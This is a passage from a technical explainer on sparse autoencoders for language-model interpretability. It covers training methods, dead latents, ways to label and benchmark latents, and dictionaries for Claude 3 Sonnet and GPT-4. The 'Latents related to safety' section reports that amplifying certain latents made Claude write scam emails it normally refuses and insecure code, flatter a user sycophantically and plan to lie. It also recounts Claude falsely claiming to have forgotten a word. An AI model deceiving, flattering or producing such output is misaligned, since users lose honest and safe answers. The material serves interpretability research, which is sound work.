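and both slopes are zero elsewhere. With θ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, a token on which z = 0.53 affects the threshold's gradient, and a token on which z = 0.9 does not. Averaged over many tokens, the first slope estimates how many activations a slightly higher threshold would remove, and the second helps estimate what removing them would do to the reconstruction. A narrow window gives noisy estimates because few tokens fall inside it, while a wide one includes tokens that a small change would not affect.

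With this loss, the researcher still has to find the λ that produces the desired L0. McDougall and colleagues therefore replace the penalty with one that has a target, L*:

λ · (2/L*) · (L0 − L*)²

The penalty's derivative with respect to L0 is 4λ(L0 − L*)/L*. With a target of 50, the derivative is 2λ when 75 latents are active, zero at 50, and −0.8λ at 40. So the penalty pushes the number of active latents up when it is below the target, which an ordinary sparsity penalty never does.

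Thresholds also make it possible to penalize individual latents that are active too often. McDougall and colleagues added this as a second penalty because frequently active latents scored slightly lower on automated tests of interpretability. A strong version of the penalty eliminated all latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens.

### Dead latents

All of these designs can leave part of the dictionary unused. When a latent's input to the ReLU is negative, its output and gradient are zero. If this happens on every token, training cannot change the latent, and it stays dead. In a TopK SAE, the same happens to a latent that never ranks among the k largest. Dead latents take up memory and computation but contribute nothing to the reconstruction.

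In 2023, Bricken and colleagues reset dead latents by resampling, which gave them new directions taken from activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for January 2024, part of a series of informal research notes, reported that the proportion of dead latents rose with the size of the SAE and could easily exceed half in very large ones, even with resampling.

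The notes proposed a method called ghost grads, which adds a term to the loss so that dead latents receive a gradient again:

1. Run the SAE as usual and compute the residual, the part of the activation that it failed to reconstruct.
2. Run it again with only the dead latents, defined as those inactive for the last 2 million tokens, and replace their ReLU with an exponential function.
3. Scale the output of this second run to half the length of the residual.
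4. Compute the squared error between this output and the residual, scale it to the size of the ordinary reconstruction error, and add it to the loss.

The exponential is always positive and always has a positive slope, so every dead latent gets a gradient. Because the output in step 3 is shorter than the residual, training tends to increase the dead latents' values, bringing them back into use. Training also turns their directions towards what the SAE fails to reconstruct. Anthropic found few dead latents, and often none, after using ghost grads. The method roughly doubled the computation, but training a smaller SAE with no dead latents could still take less computation than training a large one with half its latents dead.

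Anthropic's recommendation of ghost grads lasted two months. In the March 2024 edition, it reported that it had fixed bugs and made other changes to its training, and that several earlier interventions no longer gave a meaningful improvement. It also added a note to the January post saying that its views on ghost grads had changed. It explained that the interventions had helped its training process at the time but that other changes had superseded them. A gain from a training trick may therefore depend on faults elsewhere in the code, which is a reason for caution about any method that only one laboratory has tested.

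TopK SAEs use a simpler relative of ghost grads. At each step, the dead latents with the largest values try to reconstruct the residual e = x − x̂, and the loss includes a small multiple of their error:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

Here ê is the dead latents' reconstruction of the residual. The extra term needs no exponential function, because selecting the largest values among the dead latents gives some of them a gradient.

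By January 2025, Anthropic had switched to JumpReLU and the straight-through estimator. The recipe in its *Circuits Updates* (2025) includes two measures against dead latents. The first is a very small penalty on every inactive latent, which grows with the distance between the latent's input and its threshold. Unlike ghost grads, this penalty needs no second run and no rule for deciding which latents are dead. The second is to set the biases so that about 10,000 latents are active on each input when training begins. Anthropic called the penalty extremely helpful and considered the initialization important.

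The recipe also has its own sparsity penalty:

λ · sum of tanh(4 · fᵢ · ‖dᵢ‖)

The function tanh rises steeply near zero and levels off at 1. A latent with a value of 0.1 and a direction of length 1 adds 0.38 to the sum, and one with a value of 1 adds 0.999. The sum is therefore close to the number of clearly active latents, and shrinking a strong latent would barely reduce it. The direction's length serves the same purpose here as in Karvonen's penalty.

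Anthropic considered the new recipe an improvement and hoped it would give other groups a useful starting point. It rescaled the activations so that the same λ would mean the same thing for models of different sizes. But it had not extensively tested each choice separately, and the notes contain no comparison with earlier recipes, so they are weak evidence that any particular part of the recipe is necessary.

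### Methods in current use

Google and Anthropic both moved to JumpReLU, with different penalties. Gemma Scope 2 uses the quadratic penalty, along with Matryoshka training, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. BatchTopK is common in academic work because it makes L0 easy to control. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art. A trained BatchTopK SAE is converted to use a threshold, so the two differ mainly in how they are trained.

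*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs of each type on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B after layer 12. The last row is the paper's own method, group bias adaptation (GBA), which assigns each latent a target frequency, from very common to very rare. GBA lowers a latent's bias when the latent is active too often and raises it when the latent is almost never active.

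| Method | L0 | Variance explained | Latents in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 469 | 0.816 | 74% |
| Gated | 409 | 0.871 | 92% |
| TopK | 334 | 0.859 | 87% |
| BatchTopK | 339 | 0.859 | 77% |
| JumpReLU | 305 | 0.855 | 71% |
| GBA | 309 | 0.902 | 97% |

The L1 SAE explained the least variance even though it had the most active latents, which should have made reconstruction easier. This supports dropping L1. There is much less reason to choose one replacement over another, because TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU reconstruct almost equally well, and all six methods scored between 0.956 and 0.959 when classifiers used their latents to detect known concepts. Dead latents also remain a problem, with more than a quarter of the JumpReLU dictionary unused.

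### What a badly chosen L0 does

Most of the evidence for these replacements is that they reconstruct activations better than the older methods at the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that this comparison can favour the wrong dictionary, because an SAE whose L0 is lower than the number of truly active features can improve its reconstruction by mixing features together.

For example, suppose two features have perpendicular directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only one latent may be active at a time. Half of the inputs that contain feature 1 also contain feature 2, and both features have the value 1.

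| Latent's direction | Error on (1, 0) | Error on (1, 1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the true feature | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| (0.8, 0.6), a mixture | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The mixture has less than half the error, so training will favor it, even though it matches neither feature. With two latents active, the true directions would reconstruct both inputs perfectly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same behaviour in trained SAEs. They generated artificial activations from five perpendicular features, of which two were active on average. They then started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. The latents for four of the features all absorbed some of the fifth feature's direction when it tended to occur with those four, and a negative amount of it when it tended not to. The negative case is more worrying for language models,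 because most pairs of topics rarely occur together. In their example, a latent for French poetry could end up with a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter.

A repeat of the test used 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the true features. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. This SAE still had a lower squared error (2.73) than a dictionary of the true features also limited to an L0 of 5 (4.88), so a researcher who compared the two on reconstruction would discard the correct one. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct.

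Early in training, it is also safer for L0 to be too high than too low. An SAE whose L0 started at 20 and gradually fell to 11 still learned the correct features, but one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 did not fully recover. Google and Anthropic both increase the weight of the sparsity penalty gradually during training, and Anthropic starts with thousands of active latents, so their SAEs approach the final L0 from above.

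Other experiments show the harm of setting L0 too high. Chen and colleagues built artificial activations in 42 dimensions for the test with 128 known directions mentioned earlier. Half of the inputs had 3 active features and half had 20. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it. They also reported results for a threshold of 0.8.

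| K | Recovered at 0.9 | Recovered at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.4% | 100% |
| 30 | 24.2% | 98.4% |
| 50 | 23.4% | 94.5% |

Too large a K made the latents' directions less accurate, and the percentage fell from 98.4% to 23.4%. The last column shows that the SAE still had a latent in roughly the right direction for nearly every feature. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees, and 0.8 to 37 degrees. The average input had only 11.5 active features, but the test included no K below 20, so it does not show what happens when K is too small.

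GBA recovered all the features in this test only when its target frequencies covered the right range. With badly chosen frequencies it recovered 3.9% of them, less than TopK at any of the three settings. GBA users must choose frequencies instead of K, though Chen and colleagues argue that a wide range is a safe default.

Better reconstruction also came with worse feature recovery in the toy comparison of TopK and L1. As k rose from 4 to 13 in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, TopK's reconstruction error fell from 0.011 to 0.0003, while the share of features it recovered fell from 100% to 11%. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found a related problem in SAEs trained on language models. As k grew, reconstruction improved, but rare latents that were active on a text became less likely to stay active on a paraphrase of it. The failures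 occurred at the cutoff, where a small change in wording can alter which latents are in the top k. Adding a training term that keeps the ranking more stable between a text and its paraphrase raised the reliability of rare latents by 8.8 percentage points.

Nobody knows how many features are active in a real language model, so researchers need an indirect way to choose L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing the L0 that minimizes the average absolute cosine similarity between the dictionary directions of all pairs of latents. If many latents have absorbed parts of the same features, their directions will overlap more than they should. In the toy model with 50 features, the minimum was at the true value of 11. On Gemma 2 2B, classifiers built on a few latents worked best at the L0 this method selected. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is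 too low.

The agreement on Gemma is encouraging, but the argument depends on a model having a definite set of features and therefore a correct L0. Cunningham and colleagues had found no sign of a natural setting when they varied sparsity. The results on paraphrases also suggest that raising L0 harms rare latents, so one value may not suit every purpose. Google leaves the choice to users by including SAEs with target L0s of 10, 50 and 150 in Gemma Scope 2, for selected layers of each Gemma 3 model.

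## How learned features are labelled and tested

A trained sparse autoencoder has thousands or millions of unlabelled latents, and researchers have to work out what each one responds to. The label they give a latent is a hypothesis, and it can be wrong even when the autoencoder reconstructs activations well.

### Writing and scoring a label

A person can label a latent by reading passages that activate it, but this is too slow for a whole dictionary. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a pipeline that uses language models instead, and several later studies use a version of it:

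1. Run the model and its SAE on 10 million tokens of text, recording where each latent is active.
2. For each latent, pick 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it is active. Mark the active tokens and list how strongly each one activates the latent.
3. Ask a language model to describe what the marked tokens have in common. The answer is the label.
4. Give a language model the label and some new passages, and ask it to predict which of them activate the latent.

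The last step, testing the label, can be done in several ways. Cunningham and colleagues used simulation, in which a language model uses the label to estimate the latent's value on every token. This takes a lot of computation, so Paulo and colleagues proposed simpler yes-or-no tests. In detection, the language model judges whether a passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, researchers mark some tokens in the passage, and the language model judges whether those tokens activate the latent. A label that gives the right word but the wrong context can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so it helps to run both. Across 81 labels, fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

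The pipeline cannot properly label some latents. A 32-token passage is too short to show a pattern that depends on a longer stretch of text. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, about 15% were never active in the 10-million-token sample, so there were no examples to base labels on.

### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a passage that fits the label but does not activate the latent, and a false negative is a passage that activates the latent but does not fit the label. For the Arabic script latent described earlier, the prefix "al-" is a false positive because it is Arabic but does not activate the latent. The tokens that activate the latent but are not in Arabic script are false negatives.

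Looking only at a latent's top activations hides both kinds of error. False negatives were rare when the Arabic latent was strongly active but common when it was barely active. False positives never appear in a list of activating passages, because they occur only where the latent is inactive.

Paulo and colleagues measured how the choice of examples affects labels by testing each label on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages, with the activating ones spread evenly from weak to strong. Labels written from the top-activating examples were better at ruling out non-activating passages but missed more of the activating ones, especially where the latent was weakly active. Labels written from a broader sample covered more of the latent's behaviour but were sometimes too vague to be useful.

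A balanced test, with equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, can make a label look better than it is, because most latents are active on very little text. Suppose a latent is active on one passage in 10,000, and its label correctly classifies 90% of activating passages and 95% of the others. Its accuracy on a balanced test is 92.5%. But in a million ordinary passages, the label would pick out 90 of the 100 that activate the latent, along with almost 50,000 that do not. Testing on randomly chosen text does not solve the problem because, as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) points out, the sample may contain no passages that activate a rare latent. A better test includes near misses, which resemble the activating passages but lack the property in the label.

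### What an average score hides

Studies usually report the average label score over a random sample of latents, which gives a latent active once in a million tokens the same weight as one active on every second token. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in March 2025 that this can be very misleading. They imagined an SAE in which most latents each respond to one specific pair of adjacent tokens, while a small group of uninterpretable latents does nearly all the reconstruction.

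Suppose 9,900 latents are each active on one token in 10,000 and have a label score of 0.9, while another 100 are each active on half of all tokens and score 0.1. The simple average is 0.89. But about 51 latents are active on a typical token, and 50 of them come from the low-scoring group. Weighting each score by how often the latent is active gives an average of 0.12.

Weighting also changed the results for real SAEs. When Smith and colleagues compared several designs on Gemma 2 9B, the simple averages showed no clear pattern, but the weighted averages fell as L0 rose for nearly every design. At every level of sparsity, latents that were active more often had lower scores. Zhang and Wang found something similar when they ranked latents by their share of the total activation. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten most frequently active latents supplied a median of 7.8% of the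 activation on an input, and more than 30% in some SAEs. The latents with the largest shares were harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. An analyst who studies a single sentence will therefore see less interpretable latents than the published average suggests.

### Changing a latent's value

Even a label that predicts a latent's activation perfectly describes only a correlation. To find out whether the latent affects the output, researchers change its value and run the model's later layers on the result. They either set the latent to zero (ablation) or raise or lower it to shift the model's behaviour (steering).

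How they put the change back into the model matters. An SAE splits an activation h into a reconstruction and an error e:

h = b + Dz + e

Here z lists the latents' values, D is the dictionary and b is the decoder's constant vector. Suppose a researcher changes z to z′. The obvious next step is to decode the new values and put b + Dz′ in place of h, but this also deletes e. Any change in the output then combines the effect of the edit with the effect of losing the error. Adding e back solves the problem:

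h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

The activation now changes only by the difference between each latent's new and old values, multiplied by that latent's direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend this version.

The earlier example with four latents shows how large the confusion can be. The activation was (1.5, 2), the reconstruction (2.2, 1.6) and the error (−0.7, 0.4). Latent 1 had a value of 1 and the direction (1, 0). Ablating it gives:

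| Method | New activation | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute the edited reconstruction | (1.2, 1.6) | (−0.3, −0.4) |
| Keep the error | (0.5, 2) | (−1, 0) |

The second method removes exactly latent 1's contribution. The change in the first method is −0.5 times latent 2's direction, (0.6, 0.8). A researcher who substituted the reconstruction would therefore measure the effect of weakening latent 2's direction and attribute it to latent 1.

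A simple check is to set z′ = z, which makes no edit. The error-preserving formula then leaves the activation unchanged, while substitution still replaces it with the reconstruction. The Pythia-70M experiment showed that this replacement alone can make the model's predictions much worse. Even when the error is kept, a large edit can produce an activation unlike any that the model normally computes, so researchers also need to compare the edit with others of the same size and measure unintended effects.

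Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tested whether ablating a latent in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B changes the scores of the output tokens it is predicted to promote. They predicted these tokens by multiplying the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores. In each layer they tested, they ablated 100 latents whose top tokens formed a coherent group, such as variants of the word "trust", and paired each with a latent of similar size that was active at the same position but had no coherent top tokens. Ablating the coherent latent had the larger effect on the score of its predicted token in 88–100% of pairs. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across the tests, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other latents. This is good evidence that the predicted effects are real, although each test used the passage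 on which the latent was most active.

### What an intervention can prove

The model may use a latent even if ablating it changes nothing, because another pathway may carry the same information. A successful edit can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample that Makelov and others published in 2024. In a simplified version, an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0 in normal operation, but changing it would affect later layers.

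Suppose a researcher suspects that the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) represents the concept. The researcher takes the activation from an input without the concept and replaces its diagonal part with that of an input with the concept. The two activations differ by (2, 0), which has a diagonal part of (1, 1), so the edited activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The second coordinate is now active and the output changes as the researcher expected, but through a pathway the model was not using before the edit.

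Labels are also a poor guide to which latents will steer the model's output. Anthropic reported an example in May 2026 from a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary that spans several layers. When the model was asked the colour of grass, two latents that both seemed to represent green were active on the same token. They had similar top examples and promoted similar output tokens. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the other had no effect.

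The two latents behaved differently because they affected different later latents. The latent that steered the answer was connected to latents for naming colours, including one for producing the word "green". The other was connected to latents for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. Suppressing this second latent did change the answer when the question asked for green's code.

Anthropic then tested whether these connections help predict which latents steer. It assembled ten groups of three to five similar latents. In each group, exactly one latent changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group from most to least likely to steer. A score of 0 means it always ranked the steering latent first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

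| Information about each latent | Score |
|---|---|
| Top activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Examples and connected latents | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus did barely better than chance when given only the examples that researchers normally use for labelling. Adding the connections helped, but its predictions remained poor. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, and ten groups chosen for their similarity cannot show how often the problem occurs across a whole dictionary.

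Some latents have a clear effect on a model's output but no good description of what activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that made Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation, although its label was only slightly better than chance at predicting when it was active. They therefore proposed a score for labels that describe effects. It measures how much more probability a language model assigns to the label when given text generated with the latent turned up. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this measure, so some latents that seem uninterpretable may be easier to describe by their effects than by what activates them.

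### SAEBench

Testing one latent at a time does not tell a researcher which SAE to use. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, combined eight measures into a test suite that has become the standard way to compare SAEs:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Automated interpretability | How well labels predict activation on new text |
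| Sparse probing | How accurately a classifier can detect a known concept from one or a few latents |
| Feature absorption | Whether a latent for a general property fails on cases that a more specific latent covers |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact about something and leave related facts alone |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology but not other knowledge |
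| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether ablating a few latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether ablating the latents for one category harms only the classifier for that category |

In the RAVEL test, researchers copy selected latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language. The spurious correlation removal (SCR) test uses a classifier that was trained to recognise professions but may have learned to rely on gender. Ablating the latents for gender should make the classifier more accurate.

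Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than competing designs but did best on five of the eight measures. This is evidence against choosing SAEs by reconstruction alone, but only if the other measures are sound. Three later studies examined whether they are.

### SAEs on random transformers

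If a score reflects what a model has learned, it should fall when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a later version of the study of random transformers mentioned earlier, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of five versions of each model:

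- the trained model;
- a model with every weight replaced by random noise of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept;
- the model as it was before training;
- the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding, so that the input carried no information about the text.

Heap and colleagues labelled 100 latents from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the version given meaningless inputs scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and randomized versions was wider in the smallest model, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in their one-layer transformer.

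However, Heap and colleagues found that the latents differed in how widely their activation was spread over different tokens. In random models, latents at every depth mostly responded to one or a few tokens, such as the word "papers". In the trained model, the spread increased with depth, and some latents responded to many different tokens that still fitted one label. A random network passes on information about which token it received, and a latent for a single word is very easy to label.

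A high average label score is therefore not evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. Researchers need to compare label scores with those from a random model before drawing conclusions from them. SAEs on trained models may still find more than those on random ones, and the study's measure of spread suggests that they do.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE. Their main tests used dictionaries of 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each trained on 500 million tokens. One version had a decoder frozen at random directions. Another had a frozen encoder, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. In the third, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random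 starting point.

The third version scored very close to a fully trained SAE, with 0.87 against 0.90 on label accuracy, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. These results weaken the case for treating such scores as proof that an SAE's directions match the model's own features.

Calling this version "random" understates how much it could learn, though. A decoder direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the decoder had plenty of room to learn. The encoder was also free to learn which inputs should activate each latent.

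The fully frozen versions did noticeably worse on some tests. With 160 latents active, a normal JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance, compared with 58% for a frozen decoder and 60% for a frozen encoder. On RAVEL, which tests causal editing, normal BatchTopK SAEs scored about 0.73 and the frozen versions scored between 0.57 and 0.63. Reconstruction and causal editing tests can therefore still detect a badly damaged SAE. Sparse probing was less sensitive. With 225 latents active, normal and frozen-decoder SAEs both scored 0.70 and a frozen encoder scored 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. A likely reason is that, among tens of thousands of latents, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

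Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether SAEs could recover known features from artificial data, which had 3,200 feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three types recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. The test was hard because so many active features in so few dimensions cause a lot of interference, but TopK recovered 99.9% when all features were equally common. They describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods and not a verdict against SAEs.

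### How reliable the benchmark is

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, which he had helped to build. He began by running each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so that any variation in the score was noise. From this he calculated how far apart two single runs must be before the difference is reliable:

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
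|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents ablated | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents ablated | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The threshold for TPP is almost as large as the score. The threshold for probing with one latent is 0.035, which is larger than the 0.03 gap that Korznikov and colleagues found between normal and partly random SAEs, so this test could easily miss a real difference between them.

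Chanin also tracked SAEs' scores during training, when they should rise. With 500 latents ablated, SCR and TPP scores fell instead. Finally, he trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with known features and checked whether the benchmark ranked them correctly. Sparse probing did reasonably well. For single features that the SAEs were large enough to learn, its scores had a rank correlation of between 0.49 and 0.76 with the accuracy of the learned directions. The correlation for TPP with 10 latents was −0.03. For SCR, it was 0.65 with 10 latents but −0.64 with 500, and even with 10, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

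Chanin recommends abandoning SCR and TPP. Matryoshka SAEs did better on five measures, including these two, so their advantage now depends on the other three: sparse probing, RAVEL and feature absorption. The version of sparse probing with 113 datasets was the most reliable test in the audit and could distinguish very different SAEs. But when Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, only seven of 34 scores differed by clearly more than the noise, and four of those measured reconstruction. Many published improvements to SAEs are small changes of this kind. He could not check automated interpretability or RAVEL against known features, because both need real text and a real language model.

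### Four claims about a latent

A benchmark score describes a whole dictionary, but most uses of an SAE depend on claims about particular latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four such claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The label describes what activates the latent | A few strongly activating passages | Correct predictions on new text, including near misses, from a label that does not fit similar latents equally well |
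| The latent predicts some property of the text | A correlation in the data used to find the latent | Accuracy on new kinds of data, compared with a classifier trained on the original activations with the same information |
| The model uses the latent in a computation | The latent is active when the behaviour occurs, or an uncontrolled edit changes the behaviour | Edits that keep the reconstruction error, inputs that differ only in the relevant meaning, and tests of other pathways |
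| Changing the latent controls behaviour | A few successful examples | Comparison with other control methods after equal tuning, with checks for side effects and lasting effects |

Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. A latent could accurately identify negative film reviews even if no later layer used it. Increasing its activation could also make the model write negative reviews through a pathway like the one in Makelov's counterexample. The latent would then be useful for control without being part of how the model normally evaluates a film.

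## What sparse dictionaries found in large language models

The early experiments did not show whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would work on a model large enough to be useful. Anthropic and OpenAI tested this in May and June 2024 with dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Both companies have since used SAEs to investigate misbehaviour in newer models, and other groups have published dictionaries for models that anyone can download.

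### Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They chose this layer because they expected it to contain abstract features. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and all three used the L1 penalty. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

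One latent in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. To test this label, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well it fitted about 1,000 passages that activated the latent. The label fitted well when the activation was strong, but the passages with weaker activations included some about other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. They had no equally rigorous way to measure how often the latent missed a mention of the bridge. As a basic check, they tested it on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It had the highest average activation of any latent on every version. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

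When the researchers held this latent at ten times its maximum observed value, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The effect fits the latent's label, but such a large intervention gives little evidence about what the latent does at its usual strength.

A latent for errors in code was more abstract. It was active on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme programs, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid function inputs. Raising its value on correct code made the model predict an error message. Lowering it on faulty code made the model predict the output the program would have given without the bug. General damage to the activations might explain the false error message, but it would be unlikely to make the model predict the bug-free output.

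Another latent was active on the names of functions that add numbers, including those that add only by calling another function. With this latent turned up, the model gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

These latents were not copies of neurons. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% of latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer.

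Templeton and colleagues also looked for intermediate steps in reasoning. They gave Claude the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and set each active latent to zero in turn. The five latents with the largest effect on the correct answer, Sacramento, represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers latent ranked only 70th by activation strength and the California latent 97th, so both were easy to overlook. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects.

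Attribution, a faster method, uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing each latent. Eight of its top ten latents were among the ten whose removal had the largest measured effects. Templeton and colleagues described the Kobe Bryant prompt as somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts they mainly found latents for the input or the output. Anthropic later traced longer chains of latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

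### Latents related to safety

Some of the latents concerned behaviour that could make a model dangerous. Templeton and colleagues tested several by holding them at multiples of their maximum observed values:

| Latent | Multiple | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in code | 5 | Writes a C program with a buffer overflow |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Calls a user who claims to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" an unmatched genius |
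| Secrecy | 5 | Plans in its written reasoning to lie to the user |
| Scam emails | 10 | Writes a scam email that it would normally refuse to write |
| AI assistant | −2 | Describes itself as a person |

In a case study of deception, researchers asked Claude to forget a word. Claude falsely replied that it had, though a transformer cannot delete text it has already read. Just before the reply, a latent for inner conflict was active. Setting this latent to twice its maximum value made Claude reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it. A latent for openness and honesty had a similar effect. Since two different latents could correct the answer, the experiment does not show that either one caused the original falsehood.

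Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the existence of these latents. A model trained on many stories about lying needs some way to represent it, which is different from lying itself. They also found that questions to Claude about itself activated latents for ghosts, robots and dangerous AI. These latents could have harmless uses, since a model may need a representation of emotion to write that it has none. They wrote that their work did not show that any latent was useful for safety. They thought it would be more informative to study when the latents are active, for example during an attempt to bypass the model's safeguards.

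### GPT-4

A few weeks later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which describes a TopK SAE with 16 million latents trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. Only 7% of these latents were dead, compared with about 65% in Anthropic's largest dictionary. In OpenAI's tests, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. The two most important countermeasures were the extra loss term for dead latents described earlier and starting training with each latent's encoder row equal to its decoder direction.

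Gao and colleagues also proposed a more informative way to measure how much performance a model loses when a reconstruction replaces its activations. The usual method compares the reconstruction with deleting the activations, which makes any reconstruction look good. Their SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss by that method. Their new measure was the amount of computation needed to train a model to the same loss. With the reconstruction inserted at a single layer, GPT-4 had the same loss as a model trained with 10% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-4. Whatever accounted for the lost performance was in the part of the activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

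The error fell predictably as dictionaries grew. With n latents in total and k active at a time, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that is equivalent to

FVU ≈ 0.61 · k^0.26 · n^−(0.017 + 0.042 ln k) + 0.27 · k^−0.085

The first term shrinks as n increases, but the second does not depend on n. It is the error that would remain with an unlimited number of latents. The formula gives these values:

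| Active latents (k) | 1 million latents | 16 million latents | Unlimited latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Increasing the dictionary sixteenfold at k = 32 removes only about a sixth of the error, and more than half would remain no matter how many latents were added. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise or structure that sparse directions do not capture. The formula applies only when k is small compared with the number of dimensions, since reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that number. The researchers also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

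### Dictionary size and rare concepts

Templeton and colleagues investigated which concepts had gained a latent, since a lower average error does not show this. They used 100 to 200 names each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. For each name, they checked whether one of the five most active latents specifically represented it, then compared the results with how often the name occurred in text similar to the training data.

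Common concepts nearly always had a latent and rare ones usually did not. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of its own latent was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. This gives approximately:

| Total latents | Dead | Live latents | Frequency needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
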